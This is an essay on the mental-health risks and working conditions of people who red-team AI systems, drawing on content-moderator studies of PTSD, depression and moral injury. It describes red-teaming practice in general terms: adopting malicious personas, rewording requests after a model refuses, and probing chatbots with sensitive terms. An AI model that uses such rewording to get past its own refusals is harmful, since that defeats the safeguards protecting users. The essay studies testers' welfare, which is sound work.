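# The welfare and informed consent of people who red-team AI systems

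## What AI red teamers do and how the work can harm them

AI red teamers test an AI system by acting as adversaries and trying to make it produce harmful or forbidden output, so that its developer can fix the faults they find before the public encounters them. The US military coined the term "red teaming" for war games in which some of its own forces played the enemy. The colour refers to the Soviet Union, the enemy during the Cold War. Computer-security specialists later adopted the name for mock attacks on networks. After ChatGPT launched in late 2022, red teaming quickly became a routine step in releasing chatbots and image generators. OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and Meta all use red teams.

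Some of these tests require a person to spend hours writing and reading about abuse, violence, hatred or suicide. Researchers have studied how well the tests work far more than how they affect the tester. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge* (Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues, 2024) argues that the two subjects should be considered together. Gillespie and colleagues, who work at Microsoft Research, point out that red teaming is a job as well as a way of evaluating a model, and that somebody has to decide what counts as harm before the testing can begin. They ask whose values settle that decision, on what terms the testers work, and how the work affects them psychologically. The essay reports no new fieldwork and argues largely by analogy with social media, where companies for years kept the people who screened harmful posts out of sight, and concern for those people's health came late.

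### One testing session

*OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes the written instructions that testers start with. These may cover what the model can do, which safeguards it already has, which risks matter most and how to record results. Some campaigns let testers explore freely, while others fix the topics beforehand. For violence and self-harm, OpenAI's sample question is whether the model refuses to give answers that would support or enable them.

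Next she invents a user. She may take on the persona of a harasser, a sex trafficker, a racist or a terrorist and work out what that person would want from the system. The user can also be someone without malicious intent, such as Gillespie and colleagues' example of a person with a history of eating disorders who asks for dieting advice. Building a convincing persona can take research. A participant in *AURA* (Zhang, Amores and colleagues, 2024), a study of people who moderate, label or red-team digital content, said the work meant going into white supremacist blogs, absorbing how people there used language and bringing it back to the team.

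She then writes to the model as that user, reads the reply and decides whether to go on. The length of these exchanges varies a good deal. For *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 people who build or reuse collections of test prompts. Nineteen worked with single messages, and three studied longer conversations. Fifteen were doctoral students, so the proportion may well differ among people who test products for a living.

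When the model produces something it should not, the tester has to read it closely enough to judge it. OpenAI asks its outside testers to document what they find. A typical record contains the prompt and output, or the whole conversation, along with a harm category, a risk level and a note explaining that level. The tester then starts again with another request or persona. *When Testing AI Tests Us* (Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2025) calls this repeated cycle interactional labour. Her employer considers an afternoon productive when she has drawn out and read a lot of bad output.

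Inside a company, the testing session is one part of a longer workday. Ren, Cheon and Li (2025), in *Organization Matters*, interviewed 17 people in China who did red teaming or worked closely with it, and identified four linked steps: guessing at the risks, designing the tests, running them and proposing fixes. One tester started the day by reading about new AI technology and possible threats, then planned tests with colleagues, ran them and wrote a report for the departments concerned. Another, who oversaw a bot that comments on social media posts, worked from a list of keywords. An outside expert testing a government chatbot received four to five thousand sensitive terms and wrote prompts to see whether the system would repeat them.

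### Who does the testing

In-house staff have the most secure position. They usually have permanent jobs and know how the models work. But Gillespie and colleagues note that they may not be able to refuse a red-teaming request, and that a non-disclosure agreement (a contract that forbids a worker to discuss specified information) may stop them from raising concerns in public. In-house red teamers can also be junior. Ren and colleagues learned of one team that consisted of four part-time interns. At another company, by one woman's account, managers gradually moved all testing for AI-generated pornography to women after male colleagues found that the work affected their health and sex lives.

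Companies also pay outsiders to red-team their systems. Specialist firms do this under contract, and larger numbers of crowdworkers do it as small paid tasks on online platforms. In an early Anthropic project, several hundred untrained crowdworkers tried to make a chatbot behave badly and then rated its answers for harm. According to *Worker Discretion Advised* (2025), crowdworkers often do such tasks alone and without preparation, whereas a technology company's direct employees may get training or mental health support.

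Outside experts come in for shorter periods. OpenAI recruited more than 50 before it released GPT-4 in March 2023, most of them from cybersecurity or "trust and safety", the industry's name for work on preventing misuse. The range of expertise has since widened. In *Red teaming with faith leaders*, Lutz and Weyl (2026) brought together 11 Christian, Jewish and Muslim leaders to test ChatGPT-5, reasoning that many people in a crisis turn to clergy before they turn to a therapist. Some experts receive early access, credits for using the model or only a boost to their reputation instead of money. Volunteers at public events get even less. More than 2,000 people, including novices and children, tested large language models at the DEF CON hacking conference in 2023, with only whatever protection the organisers chose to provide.

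Exposure to harmful content varies widely between these settings, and is hard to predict from a job title. In the AURA survey, which Zhang and colleagues ran in 2023, only nine of the 67 respondents did any red teaming, and four of those nine also moderated and labelled content. The nine reported a median of 15 hours a week with harmful content, and 1.5 hours a day at a stretch. Among all 67 respondents, 61% spent 30 to 40 hours a week on it. The red-teaming figures are rough because they come from only nine people, but they suggest that red teamers' exposure was often part-time in 2023.

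### When the material is disturbing and when it is not

Much adversarial testing doesn't expose anyone to upsetting material. *The Human Factor in AI Red Teaming* (Zhang, Milton and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes red teamers who look for bugs and security holes from those who provoke a system into racist, sexist or otherwise prejudiced output. Ren and colleagues turned away two volunteers for their study because they tested AI in automated textile manufacture, where a failure meant substandard cloth. One woman they interviewed flooded a virtual try-on app with commands and checked how it performed on a weak network. Testing for grave risks can also mean reading unremarkable material, such as code that might help someone break into a bank. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) recommends having a model write and run code, with cybersecurity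 experts judging whether the result is dangerous.

The risk to the tester depends first on the harm category. Violence, child abuse, self-harm and hate speech are the obvious high-risk categories, and eight of the nine red teamers in the AURA survey had worked with self-harm and with hate speech. The risk also depends on who the tester is. A participant in the same study warned that repeatedly seeing offensive material about one's own group can have a long-term effect, and Ahmad and colleagues are also particularly concerned about members of marginalised groups.

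The harm also depends on the medium. Ren and colleagues found the worst effects among people who worked with images and video, especially those who labelled graphic or pornographic material for training other systems. This finding is based on few people, since most of their interviewees worked mainly with text and only two tested video. But it is consistent with what Evan Selinger and Brenda Leong wrote about their own red teaming in the *Boston Globe* in January 2024. They described an image of a dead face hanging by its hair from someone's hand, which they expected to remember for far too long.

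Red teamers' work may be shifting towards the upsetting categories. *Locating Risk* (2025) reports that as software takes over routine labelling, people are left with the complex and sensitive tasks, including simulating harmful behaviour for adversarial tests. Kumar, Zunger and colleagues (2025) drew on tests of more than 100 generative AI products at Microsoft. They think automation can widen testing but still consider human involvement crucial. Their work included checking how a chatbot responds to users in distress. SecurityWeek reported their warning that red teamers can see disproportionate amounts of disturbing output.

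People who test AI can be distressed by the technology's possible effects on society as well as by harmful material. In September 2026, *우리가 괴물을 만드는 건가* ("Are we making a monster?"), by the Korean journalist 이 (2026), relayed a *Financial Times* report that several staff at the UK AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models, had taken leave because of mental strain. The report linked such anxiety and exhaustion to studying the dangers AI might pose to society. This kind of worry calls for different remedies from distress caused by reading too many descriptions of child abuse.

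### Why content moderators are the usual comparison

Content moderators review material that users have posted, such as messages, photographs and videos, and decide whether it may stay online. They deal with much the same categories of material as red teamers: graphic violence, hatred, sexual content, terrorism, self-harm and child abuse. The employment arrangements also look similar, with heavy use of outside contractors and strict confidentiality. A risk-management expert in Ren and colleagues' study made the comparison unprompted, describing red teaming as moderation done in advance.

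The comparison is also necessary because there is more evidence about moderators. They have worked in large numbers for well over a decade, and psychologists, journalists and courts have all examined what happens to them. *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (2026) notes that psychological research on red teamers remains limited. Findings about one group may not apply fully to the other, because the work differs. A moderator may be watching a crime that really happened to someone, while a model's output usually depicts invented events. But a red teamer has had to think up the request that produced the material. In the AURA study, Zhang and colleagues decline to assume either that red teaming is equivalent to other content work or that it is distinct from it, which seems right. Findings about moderators give good grounds for expecting harm among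 red teamers who handle similar material, but they do not show how much.

### Four ways the work can do harm

Secondary traumatic stress means trauma symptoms, such as intrusive memories and avoidance, that come from exposure to other people's trauma. One respondent to the AURA survey could no longer watch programmes or listen to podcasts that involved crimes against children, gore or severe violence. Such avoidance is a typical symptom if it results from the work.

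Burnout is exhaustion and loss of effectiveness after prolonged stress at work, and it can occur without trauma. An AURA interviewee described spending nearly a full day going through reports of toxic content and finding it incredibly draining. Months of such days could burn someone out even if no single report frightened them.

Moral injury is lasting guilt or shame after doing, failing to prevent or witnessing something that violates one's own moral beliefs. Pendse and colleagues take the idea from the psychologist Brett Litz and his co-workers. Zhang and colleagues found that the better people were at red-teaming a model, the worse they could feel about having made it produce harmful output. A tester might feel such guilt or shame even after a text-only session that didn't frighten her.

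Of the four conditions, only post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) is a psychiatric diagnosis. A moderator who screens footage of real killings could receive it if, for more than a month, he relives the scenes, avoids reminders of them, feels cut off from his family, sleeps badly and startles at small noises, and these symptoms disrupt his life. A person can have several of the four conditions at once, and the symptoms of secondary traumatic stress and PTSD overlap heavily.

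Criterion A of the DSM-5, the American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual, sets PTSD apart by requiring that symptoms follow exposure to actual or threatened death, serious injury or sexual violence. Living through the event qualifies, as does witnessing it in person or learning that it happened to a close relative or friend. Criterion A4 adds repeated or extreme exposure to the aversive details of such events, with the example of police officers who repeatedly encounter the details of child abuse. A note to A4 excludes exposure through electronic media, television, films or pictures unless it is work-related. A moderator who watches execution videos for work can therefore qualify under A4, though watching the same videos outside work would not count. Gillespie and colleagues observe that moderators suing their employers have relied on this recognition of work-related exposure.

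Red teamers fit the criterion less neatly. Real accounts of abuse that a tester reads to build a persona could count. It is much less clear that a generated picture of a killing that never happened does, because A4 refers to traumatic events. Racist abuse, in any quantity, falls outside Criterion A unless it involves death, serious injury or sexual violence. A red teamer could therefore have every symptom of PTSD, as severely as someone who meets Criterion A, and still not meet the definition. A clinician would then consider another diagnosis, such as adjustment disorder.

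### Questionnaires and diagnoses

Researchers who study large groups of workers usually hand out a symptom questionnaire rather than diagnose each person. They then count how many people score above a clinical cut-off, the score above which a disorder is probable. On the PCL-5, a common questionnaire for PTSD, people rate how much each of 20 symptoms has bothered them in the past month, from 0 to 4. Researchers often set the cut-off between 31 and 33 out of 80. The form takes a few minutes, and people can fill it in anonymously, which matters to workers who fear losing their jobs.

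In a diagnostic interview, a trained interviewer assesses what the person was exposed to, whether it meets Criterion A, when the symptoms began, whether they stem from that exposure, and how much they interfere with daily life. This takes much longer and costs more, so the samples are small.

The two methods can give quite different totals. Suppose 100 workers in a group of 1,000 have PTSD, and a questionnaire correctly flags 80% of them but wrongly flags 20% of the rest. It will flag 80 people who have the disorder and 180 who do not, for a total of 260. A newspaper could then report that 26% of the workers have "probable PTSD" when the true figure is 10%. The questionnaire is still useful for comparing groups or deciding whom to interview.

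The AURA survey measured less than either method would. Zhang and colleagues asked people to rate their sleep on a five-point scale and how often they had nightmares, flashbacks or intrusive thoughts on a seven-point scale. These ratings can show whether people with longer exposure sleep worse, but they have no cutoff score that indicates a probable disorder.

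## How repeated exposure affects content moderators

Content moderators in India assess around 1,500 items in an eight-hour shift, or one every 19 seconds, according to the University of Queensland (2025). Some items are harmless, such as spam or posts that users reported by mistake. How often moderators see something upsetting depends heavily on their employer. Gauthier, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *I've Seen Enough*, surveyed 166 moderators who worked for international contractors, and two-thirds of them had dealt with child abuse content. Spence and DeMarco (2025), in *Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles*, surveyed 160 moderators at a single company, 71 of whom came across distressing material less than once a month or never. Because exposure differs so much between moderators, estimates of the harm also vary.

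### How other people's suffering leads to symptoms

People can learn to fear something by seeing what it did to someone else. In an example from Gauthier and colleagues, a viewer sees a television report about a serious crash at a badly designed junction and then avoids the junction, which makes her safer. This kind of learning goes wrong when people come to fear things that aren't dangerous. In PTSD, places, sounds or thoughts become linked to the original event and the fear it caused, and can then trigger memories, a racing heart and an urge to get away. A moderator who has watched many videos of child abuse might react this way to a playground.

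Learning fear by observation involves the amygdala, as learning from a direct threat does, but it usually does less lasting damage. Most people who experience a potentially traumatic event never develop PTSD; Gauthier and colleagues cite an estimate that 4% do. They think moderators differ from other workers who are exposed to trauma secondhand, such as emergency dispatchers, because moderators see so many images and videos. This explanation may apply less to red teamers, who usually read about invented victims, although a vivid description could still leave them with unwanted mental images.

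Intrusive memories help to keep other symptoms going. *Evaluating image modification as a harm reduction approach in content moderation* (Lewitzka, Liebeknecht and colleagues, 2026) summarises research in which these memories triggered and worsened avoidance and low mood. The more vivid and distressing a memory is, the more likely it is to recur.

Even a short session can cause distress and unwanted memories. In *No Evidence of Protection*, McDonough, Lewitzka and colleagues (2026) had 202 online workers judge 32 pictures as a moderator would. Half the pictures clearly broke the rules, for instance by showing a dead body. Average anxiety rose from 9.3 to 14.3 on a scale from 6 to 24, and negative mood rose from 12.4 to 17.6 on a scale from 10 to 50. The participants then read an unrelated article for five minutes and pressed a key whenever one of the pictures came to mind involuntarily. They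 pressed it nearly ten times on average, or about nine times excluding one person who reported 135.

The experiment tested a coping technique, so everyone saw the upsetting pictures and no group rated only harmless ones. Telling people to watch for intrusive memories may also have caused some. But it is hard to see what besides the pictures would have made people so much more anxious during the task. The experiment can't show whether the effect lasts beyond the day, and only 13 participants had ever worked as moderators.

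How moderators interpret their reactions also matters. Those who come to believe that the world is against them, or that their future is bleak, are more likely to develop PTSD or depression. They may drink in the evenings, refuse to think about the work or keep away from reminders of it, such as playgrounds. This avoidance brings temporary relief, but it also stops them from learning that the reminders are harmless.

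Gonzalez and Matias (2025), in *Measuring the Mental Health of Content Reviewers, a Systematic Review*, describe how repeated exposure affects moderators who handle child abuse material, drawing on interviews that Spence reported in *The psychological impacts of content moderation on content moderators*. Seeing children, or the moderators' own sexual behaviour, often brought the images back. Some moderators began to avoid children, while others became hypervigilant around them or trusted other adults less. The change can be so gradual that no one, including the moderator, notices it at first.

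*Secondary Trauma by Internet Content Moderation* (Martinez-Sadurni, Casanovas and colleagues, 2024) describes a severe case seen at a psychiatric clinic in Barcelona in 2022. The patient, a 35-year-old woman with no psychiatric history, had spent five years moderating content that included sexual assault and paedophilia. For a year she had suffered panic attacks every day, along with intrusive images, insomnia and vivid nightmares. She was intensely afraid for her son's safety and yet avoided him, and her illness made it harder to work. Her doctors diagnosed PTSD and gave her psychological treatment and the antidepressant sertraline, but most of the symptoms persisted.

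One patient can't show how common such an illness is, and a clinic sees only people who become ill. But her fears matched the material she had worked with, and she had been well before. Both facts make it more plausible that the job caused her illness.

Other symptoms can develop without fear learning and are closer to burnout than to trauma. They include emotional exhaustion, cynicism and detachment, which EU-OSHA, the European Union's workplace-safety agency, lists among the risks for people who review content.

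### How many moderators score above the cut-offs

Gauthier and colleagues found their 166 moderators through outside firms linked to a large technology company, and looked mainly for people in the Philippines, India, Mexico and Colombia. Their average age was 28, and nearly three-quarters were men. They spent about three hours a day sorting potentially distressing content and had an average of 13 intrusive memories from work in the previous two weeks. On the questionnaires, 80 people (48.5% of those who answered) passed the cut-off for depression and 43 (25.9%) passed the one for PTSD. At least moderate physical complaints, such as headaches and stomach trouble, affected 114 people (68.7%). The average PTSD score was only 14, against a cut-off of 27.5, so most moderators had few PTSD symptoms while a minority had many.

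Of the 166 moderators, 43 (25.9%) scored above the cut-off for probable PTSD. All 43 were among the 90 who reported a trauma that met Criterion A, so the rate within that group was 47.8%. Gauthier and colleagues at one point apply the higher figure to the whole sample, which would mean about 79 people, but their table lists 43. The questionnaire also asks about trauma at any time of life, so some of the 90 may have been thinking of an event unrelated to work.

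The second part of the study was much smaller but looked at each person more closely. It compared 19 moderators in the Seattle area with 26 people who labelled data or provided technical support and did not expect to see anything distressing. The two groups were similar in age, sex, education, income and working hours. Everyone filled in the questionnaires, and trained interviewers assessed them at the start and again three months later. These were the numbers of people affected at the start:

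| Measure | Content moderators (19) | Data labellers and technical support (26) | Relative risk in the paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| PTSD, questionnaire cut-off | 5 | 4 | none given |
| PTSD now, interview | 1 | 0 | 3.86 |
| PTSD at any time in life, interview | 2 | 0 | 6.14 |
| Depression, questionnaire cut-off | 8 | 8 | none given |
| Mood disorder now, interview | 3 | 0 | 8.22 |
| Major depression at any time in life, interview | 11 | 7 | 2.15 |

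(The published table prints 5 instead of 4 for the comparison group's PTSD questionnaire, but it also gives 15.4%, and 15.4% of 26 is 4.)

Five of the moderators (26.3%) had probable PTSD according to a questionnaire, but only one (5.3%) had PTSD according to an interview. Questionnaires can be expected to give a higher rate because they also flag people without the disorder. Some moderators may also have admitted more on paper than they would to a stranger. This group is too small to estimate from its five-to-one ratio how many of the 43 people in the international sample have PTSD.

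The relative risks are based on small counts. Gauthier and colleagues report that moderators were eight times more likely to have a current mood disorder, but only three moderators had one, and nobody in the comparison group did. An ordinary ratio can't be calculated when the comparison group has no cases. If one of the 26 people in that group had had a mood disorder, the ratio would have been about four. Even if the job made no difference, all three cases would fall among the moderators by chance about 7% of the time. More people had experienced depression at some point in their lives (11 moderators and 7 people in the comparison group), but those figures include episodes from before the moderators started the job.

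Interviewers also scored the severity of each person's PTSD symptoms from 0 to 80. Moderators averaged 5.6 and comparison workers 0.04. This gap is statistically very large, but part of it arises because interviewers rated symptoms only in people with a qualifying trauma, and they counted all 19 moderators but only one comparison worker as having one. On the questionnaires, the two groups did not differ significantly in the severity of either PTSD or depression. Moderators did have more physical complaints, with 17 of 19 reaching at least the moderate level, compared with 13 of 26 comparison workers. Hazardous drinking was more common among comparison workers, with ten cases compared with two among moderators. Customer support is itself stressful, as Gauthier and colleagues acknowledge, so the comparison may understate the effects of moderation.

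Three months later the moderators reported 11 work-related intrusive memories over two weeks, while the comparison workers reported about four. One moderator met the interview criteria for PTSD. The study no longer found differences in depression or mood disorders, but it had so few participants that it could easily have missed them.

Gauthier and colleagues compared their questionnaire results with PTSD rates in the general population, which range from 0.2% to 8.4% in a given year, depending on the country. Those rates come from diagnostic interviews, so the comparison makes the moderators look worse than it should. When the moderators were interviewed, 5.3% had PTSD, which is within the population range. Depression is a stronger reason for concern, because even in interviews, three of the 19 moderators had a current mood disorder, and more than half had had major depression at some time.

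The two surveys by Ruth Spence's team at Middlesex University used a less specific measure, the CORE-10, as their main questionnaire. Its ten questions cover anxiety, low mood, trauma, physical problems and daily functioning, and the total score, from 0 to 40, can't distinguish PTSD from depression. Spence and DeMarco gave it to moderators at an international entertainment company, where 160 of about 200 took part. Of these, 24.4% scored in the moderate-to-severe range, which Spence and DeMarco round up to "over a quarter" in the paper's summary. For comparison, they cite a study in which 17.2% of students scored as badly.

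Their earlier survey, *Content moderator mental health, secondary trauma and wellbeing* (2024), found moderate-to-severe distress in 34.6% of participants. It recruited through professional networks and social media, and asked moderators to pass the questionnaire on to colleagues. Most participants lived in Europe and were older and more experienced than those in the later study. Pendse and colleagues cite a figure of 93.1% for this survey, but the original paper doesn't include it. The paper reports that 6.9% scored in the healthy range, so 93.1% is probably everyone else, including people with only slight distress, which makes 34.6% the better figure for serious distress.

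Results from Africa are much worse. Abdelkadir, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Content Exposure*, gave the CORE-10 to 134 people who had moderated for Meta, TikTok or other platforms. Their average score was 21.9, about twice the 10.7 that Spence and DeMarco found, and 74 people (55%) had at least moderate-to-severe distress by their threshold of about 20 points. Spence and DeMarco reported 24.4%, but they appear to start the category at 15 points, so the gap between the surveys is even wider than the percentages suggest.

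Some of that gap must come from how people entered the studies. Abdelkadir and colleagues advertised in moderators' online groups, where those with the worst experiences may be the most eager to answer, and 83 of the 134 participants had already left the job. They excluded Meta's current moderators for fear that the company would scrutinise anyone who took part. The participants also had many troubles that employees at Spence and DeMarco's company may not have had. Several had moved abroad for the job and were living on expired work permits. One told the interviewers that his heart failed whenever he saw a police officer, because officers demanded money if he couldn't show valid papers. A questionnaire about the past week's distress will count that fear along with any distress caused by the content he moderated.

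### Whether more exposure means worse symptoms

If upsetting material causes the symptoms, people who see more of it should generally be worse off. Spence and DeMarco found this dose–response relationship. The 46 moderators who came across distressing content daily scored about 4.5 points higher on the CORE-10 than those who came across it weekly or monthly, and about 4.7 points higher than those who came across it less than monthly. These comparisons adjust for age, sex, location and time in the job. Daily exposure was also associated with more secondary trauma, but not with lower general wellbeing.

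Distress seems to jump with daily exposure rather than rise steadily with frequency. People with weekly or monthly exposure hardly differed from those who rarely saw anything distressing. Even in the daily group, 16 of the 46 people had healthy or low distress scores. The 2024 survey had a similar result, with a clear difference only between daily exposure and exposure less than once a month.

Abdelkadir and colleagues measured exposure on a finer scale with seven levels, from rare to several times a day. After they controlled for time in the job, platform, gender, employment and use of medication or drugs, each step up the scale was associated with 0.9 more points of distress, or about five and a half points from the lowest level to the highest.

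Gauthier and colleagues, by contrast, found that daily hours spent on distressing content predicted little about moderators' PTSD and depression symptoms. In the international sample, each extra hour a day was associated with a PTSD score 0.64 points higher, but the margin of error ran from a decrease of 0.64 to an increase of 1.91. Depression also rose slightly with hours, as did both conditions in the US sample, but none of these four results was statistically significant. Together they weakly support an effect and give no evidence against one. At the upper end of the margin, three more hours a day would add nearly six points to a person's PTSD score, which could take someone in the low twenties over the cut-off.

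The results probably differ mainly because Gauthier and colleagues' moderators all had similar amounts of exposure. Most spent four hours or less a day on distressing content, and the most common answers were two hours in the international sample and three in the American one. Gauthier and colleagues suspect that employers had capped the hours. So few moderators spent eight hours a day on this content that it is difficult to tell whether eight hours is worse than two. Spence and DeMarco's sample included people who never saw distressing content, so they could compare this group with people who saw it daily. Gauthier and colleagues had little chance of seeing that contrast.

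The teams also measured exposure differently. Hours spent sorting potentially distressing content are an imprecise measure, because an hour might contain one terrible video or a hundred. Spence's team asked how often people came across something distressing, which measures exposure more directly but depends more on the person answering. A moderator who is already anxious may find more of the content distressing and report daily exposure, while a colleague with the same queue reports it once a month. Some of the relationship could therefore exist because symptoms increase reported exposure.

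When Gauthier and colleagues tested the effect of longer hours, they controlled for how many intrusive memories people had and how much distress these caused. They were therefore testing whether longer hours make people worse off when their intrusive memories are equally frequent and distressing. If the work harms people largely by giving them such memories, controlling for the memories removes much of the effect of hours from the result.

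Similarly, in the 2024 survey, the relationship between exposure and distress was no longer significant once the analysis accounted for supportive colleagues, feedback about the work and guilt over taking breaks. The paper concludes that good colleagues and feedback soften the effect of exposure. That may be true, but the analysis didn't test whether exposure does less harm to people with supportive colleagues than to people without them. The result would look the same if jobs with daily exposure simply had worse working conditions.

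The findings are consistent if moving from occasional to daily exposure raises the risk, while an hour more or less makes a smaller difference to people who see such material every day. Gauthier and colleagues describe a conditional dose effect and expect a stronger relationship at longer hours. They also cite a review of other occupations that links more exposure to trauma at work with more PTSD. Their finding therefore does not justify longer shifts.

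The nine red teamers in the AURA survey reported working 1.5 hours a day at a stretch, similar to many of the moderators studied by Gauthier and colleagues. A considerable minority of those moderators had high scores, so a short daily session can't be assumed to be safe. But nobody has established a safe limit for moderators or red teamers, and an hour spent writing abusive prompts may not affect people in the same way as an hour spent sorting photographs.

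### Workplaces, negative thoughts and avoidance

Working conditions seem to matter at least as much as how often moderators see distressing material. In the 2024 survey, moderators who talked to colleagues about this material scored 3.8 points lower on the CORE-10 distress scale than those who didn't. Those who heard how their work helped users scored 3.1 points lower, and those who felt bad about taking breaks scored 3.5 points higher. Together, these three factors explained a further 23% of the variation in distress, whereas frequency of exposure had added less than 3%.

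Gauthier and colleagues asked moderators 13 questions about whether their employer took wellness seriously, for example by giving access to therapy. In both samples, moderators who rated their workplace culture as poorer were more depressed. The relationship was modest in the international sample (a standardised coefficient of −.16) and stronger in the American one (−.32), where a rating one standard deviation better went with a depression score about a third of a standard deviation lower. However, culture had no significant relationship with PTSD, and neither culture nor any other feature of the work predicted symptoms three months later. These results do not support the researchers' summary that their findings "strongly implicate organizational context", which is too strong a claim.

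Negative thoughts were by far the best predictor of symptoms. The questionnaire asked how often people had thoughts such as "I'm a loser". Frequent negative thoughts were associated with worse PTSD (.67 in the international sample and .39 in the American one) and worse depression (.74 and .72). Thinking of oneself as a loser is close to being a symptom of depression, so a strong relationship between the two is expected. Gauthier and colleagues point out that negative thoughts at the start also predicted symptoms three months later. But they apparently didn't allow for how ill people already were at the start, and people who were depressed then would often still be depressed at the follow-up. The follow-up analysis of PTSD also included only about 24 people, some of whom were not moderators.

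Avoidant coping, which means dealing with stress by denial, drinking or giving up, had a weaker but fairly consistent relationship with symptoms. It went with more depression in both samples (.30 and .34) and more PTSD in the international sample, but in the American sample it predicted PTSD only at the follow-up. Spence and DeMarco also found that it went with more general distress, while moderators who tackled problems directly had less. Their paper reports in one place that emotion-focused coping, such as seeking comfort from others, went with less distress, and in another that it went with more.

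Having people to talk to may also help. In the international sample, moderators who had told fewer people about their job had more symptoms of both PTSD and depression, as did those who felt less connected to others. But many moderators can't choose to be more open. Some of those Abdelkadir and colleagues interviewed kept quiet because of a non-disclosure agreement, and others because they feared people would judge them for watching such material. Red teamers often sign similar agreements, so this finding may well apply to them.

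Negative thoughts and avoidance could as easily result from years of upsetting work as cause someone's difficulty with it, so it doesn't follow that moderators become ill because of their personalities. Gauthier and colleagues did not predict which of their many measures would matter, so some of the weaker relationships may also be due to chance.

### Whether the job causes the symptoms

None of these surveys examined people before they became moderators. Someone with a history of depression may have taken the job because it could be done from home or because nothing better was available, and would have scored high regardless of the work. Gauthier and colleagues state that they have not shown that moderation causes mental illness, only that some moderators may be at greater risk. Some of their data dates from the later stages of the COVID-19 pandemic, when many people were isolated at home.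 Microsoft paid for the study but, according to the paper, had no role in its design, analysis or publication.

Most of the surveys measured moderators only once, which makes it hard to tell cause from effect. Poor support may make moderators depressed, but depression can also make them see their colleagues as unsupportive. According to the 2024 survey, the same may be true of breaks, because an inability to switch off may itself be a symptom. The African moderators who used medication or drugs to cope scored seven points higher on the CORE-10, probably because distress led them to use these.

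Who takes part can skew the figures in either direction. People who are angry or unwell have more reason to answer an open invitation, and doctors' diagnoses for a lawsuit cover an even more select group. Spence and DeMarco largely avoided this problem, since four-fifths of the company's moderators took part. But surveys of current staff miss everyone who quit because of the work, so they may make the job look safer than it is. Among the TikTok moderators in the African survey, 16 of the 34 who had left scored in the two highest categories of distress, compared with 14 of the 44 who were still there. The most distressed moderators may have left first. Losing their income may also have added to their distress, since former moderators with another job scored about four points lower than those without one.

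Gonzalez and Matias reviewed 143 studies that tested the validity of such questionnaires in related occupations and identified 12 questionnaires that could be adapted for content moderators. They found serious gaps in this research in the regions where much content moderation takes place. A cut-off score that works well for patients in Britain may flag too many or too few people in Kenya or the Philippines, where people may describe distress differently or be more or less willing to admit it. Spence and DeMarco suggest that some of their participants, most of whom lived in Asia, may have under-reported their distress for this reason.

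It is still reasonable to think that the work harms some people. In the experiment, anxiety rose within a single session. The Barcelona patient's fears followed the content of her work, and three surveys of very different groups found more distress among the people exposed most often. But half of the 89 moderators at Spence and DeMarco's company who had come from customer support said their wellbeing had improved since the move. The company's wellbeing service, designed for moderators, may be part of the reason, and some people may prefer moderating to dealing with angry customers.

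Better evidence would come from testing people before their first day and following them until after they leave, as Gauthier and colleagues recommend. *Longitudinal comparison of psychological outcomes of professional content moderators* tracked moderators for 18 months, but all of them were in a resilience programme, so it can't show how they would have fared without one. An employer setting up a red team could get the missing baseline quite cheaply by giving testers a confidential questionnaire before their first session and repeating it every few months, including after they leave.

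## What deliberately producing harmful output adds

A red teamer testing whether a chatbot will write a threat against someone's former partner has to ask for one herself, and if the model refuses, she has to think of a better way to ask. One red teamer quoted by Gillespie and colleagues proposed "The more sinister your imagination, the better your work" as a motto for the job.

Pendse and colleagues argue that actively producing harmful material carries risks that moderation does not. They divide interactional labour into four activities and compare each with a different profession: playing a malicious user with acting, imagining who might get hurt with psychotherapy, recording the output with war photography, and starting again with another request with content moderation. Moderators also think about victims, record what they have seen and move on to the next item, but they don't play the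 offender or help to write the material.

This difference could make red teaming easier to bear than moderation. A tester has some idea of what is coming because she has just asked for it, while a moderator may go from a spam advert to a beheading without warning. The tester also knows that the victims are usually invented. Red teaming could therefore be less harmful than moderation overall, even if writing the requests adds a new kind of harm.

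### Guilt without a victim

One objection to the idea that testers face a special risk is that they do nothing wrong. When a tester produces a threat, her employer has asked for it, nobody will receive it, and the developer will use it to make the model safer. Moral injury depends on a violation of one's own moral beliefs, and a tester who is convinced that her work is right may not feel that she has violated any. Moderators can also suffer moral injury without producing harmful content themselves, because witnessing such a violation can be enough.

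Self-discrepancy theory, which the psychologist E. Tory Higgins set out in 1987, seems to fit red teaming better. Higgins proposed that people compare who they think they are with who they would like to be and who they feel they ought to be, and that a mismatch causes distress such as guilt, shame or anxiety. A tester who turns out to be good at writing racist abuse may wonder what kind of person finds this easy. That thought can trouble her even though nobody has suffered, and it may persist even if she is told that the work is useful.

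If the theory is right, testers should feel better when somebody else has written the prompts. One red teamer whom Zhang and colleagues interviewed for AURA had used a prepared list of prompts and found it reassuring to think, "okay, I didn't come up with this". A model's answer doesn't depend on who wrote the prompt, so the relief probably came from not being the author. This is only one person's remark, but it bears more directly on red teaming than studies of other professions do.

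### Soldiers, actors and a virtual victim

Most of the support that Pendse and colleagues offer comes from other activities, including war and slaughterhouse work. Several studies of American veterans, including those who served in the Gulf War and in Iraq, found more PTSD symptoms among people who had killed. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for demographic factors and exposure to violence, which helps separate the effect of doing something terrible from the effect of seeing it. Slaughterhouse workers also have PTSD symptoms, intrusive thoughts, and higher rates of depression and anxiety, which Pendse and colleagues link to killing animals.

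Veterans and slaughterhouse workers cause real deaths, however. A veteran may feel guilty about a particular man he shot, and a red teamer has no such person to think about. Slaughterhouse workers often do dangerous, exhausting jobs for low pay, and those conditions could also cause depression. These studies make it plausible that taking part in violence does more harm than witnessing it, but they can't show that this is true when the violence is imaginary.

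Undercover police officers are a closer match, since they pretend to be criminals for a good purpose. Gillespie and colleagues mention a "loss of self" that sometimes occurs among them, and suggest that regularly breaking rules for the greater good might affect red teamers in a similar way. But red teamers deceive software rather than real people, who may trust an undercover officer and may also be dangerous. Red teamers can also stop when they like, or at least when their shift ends.

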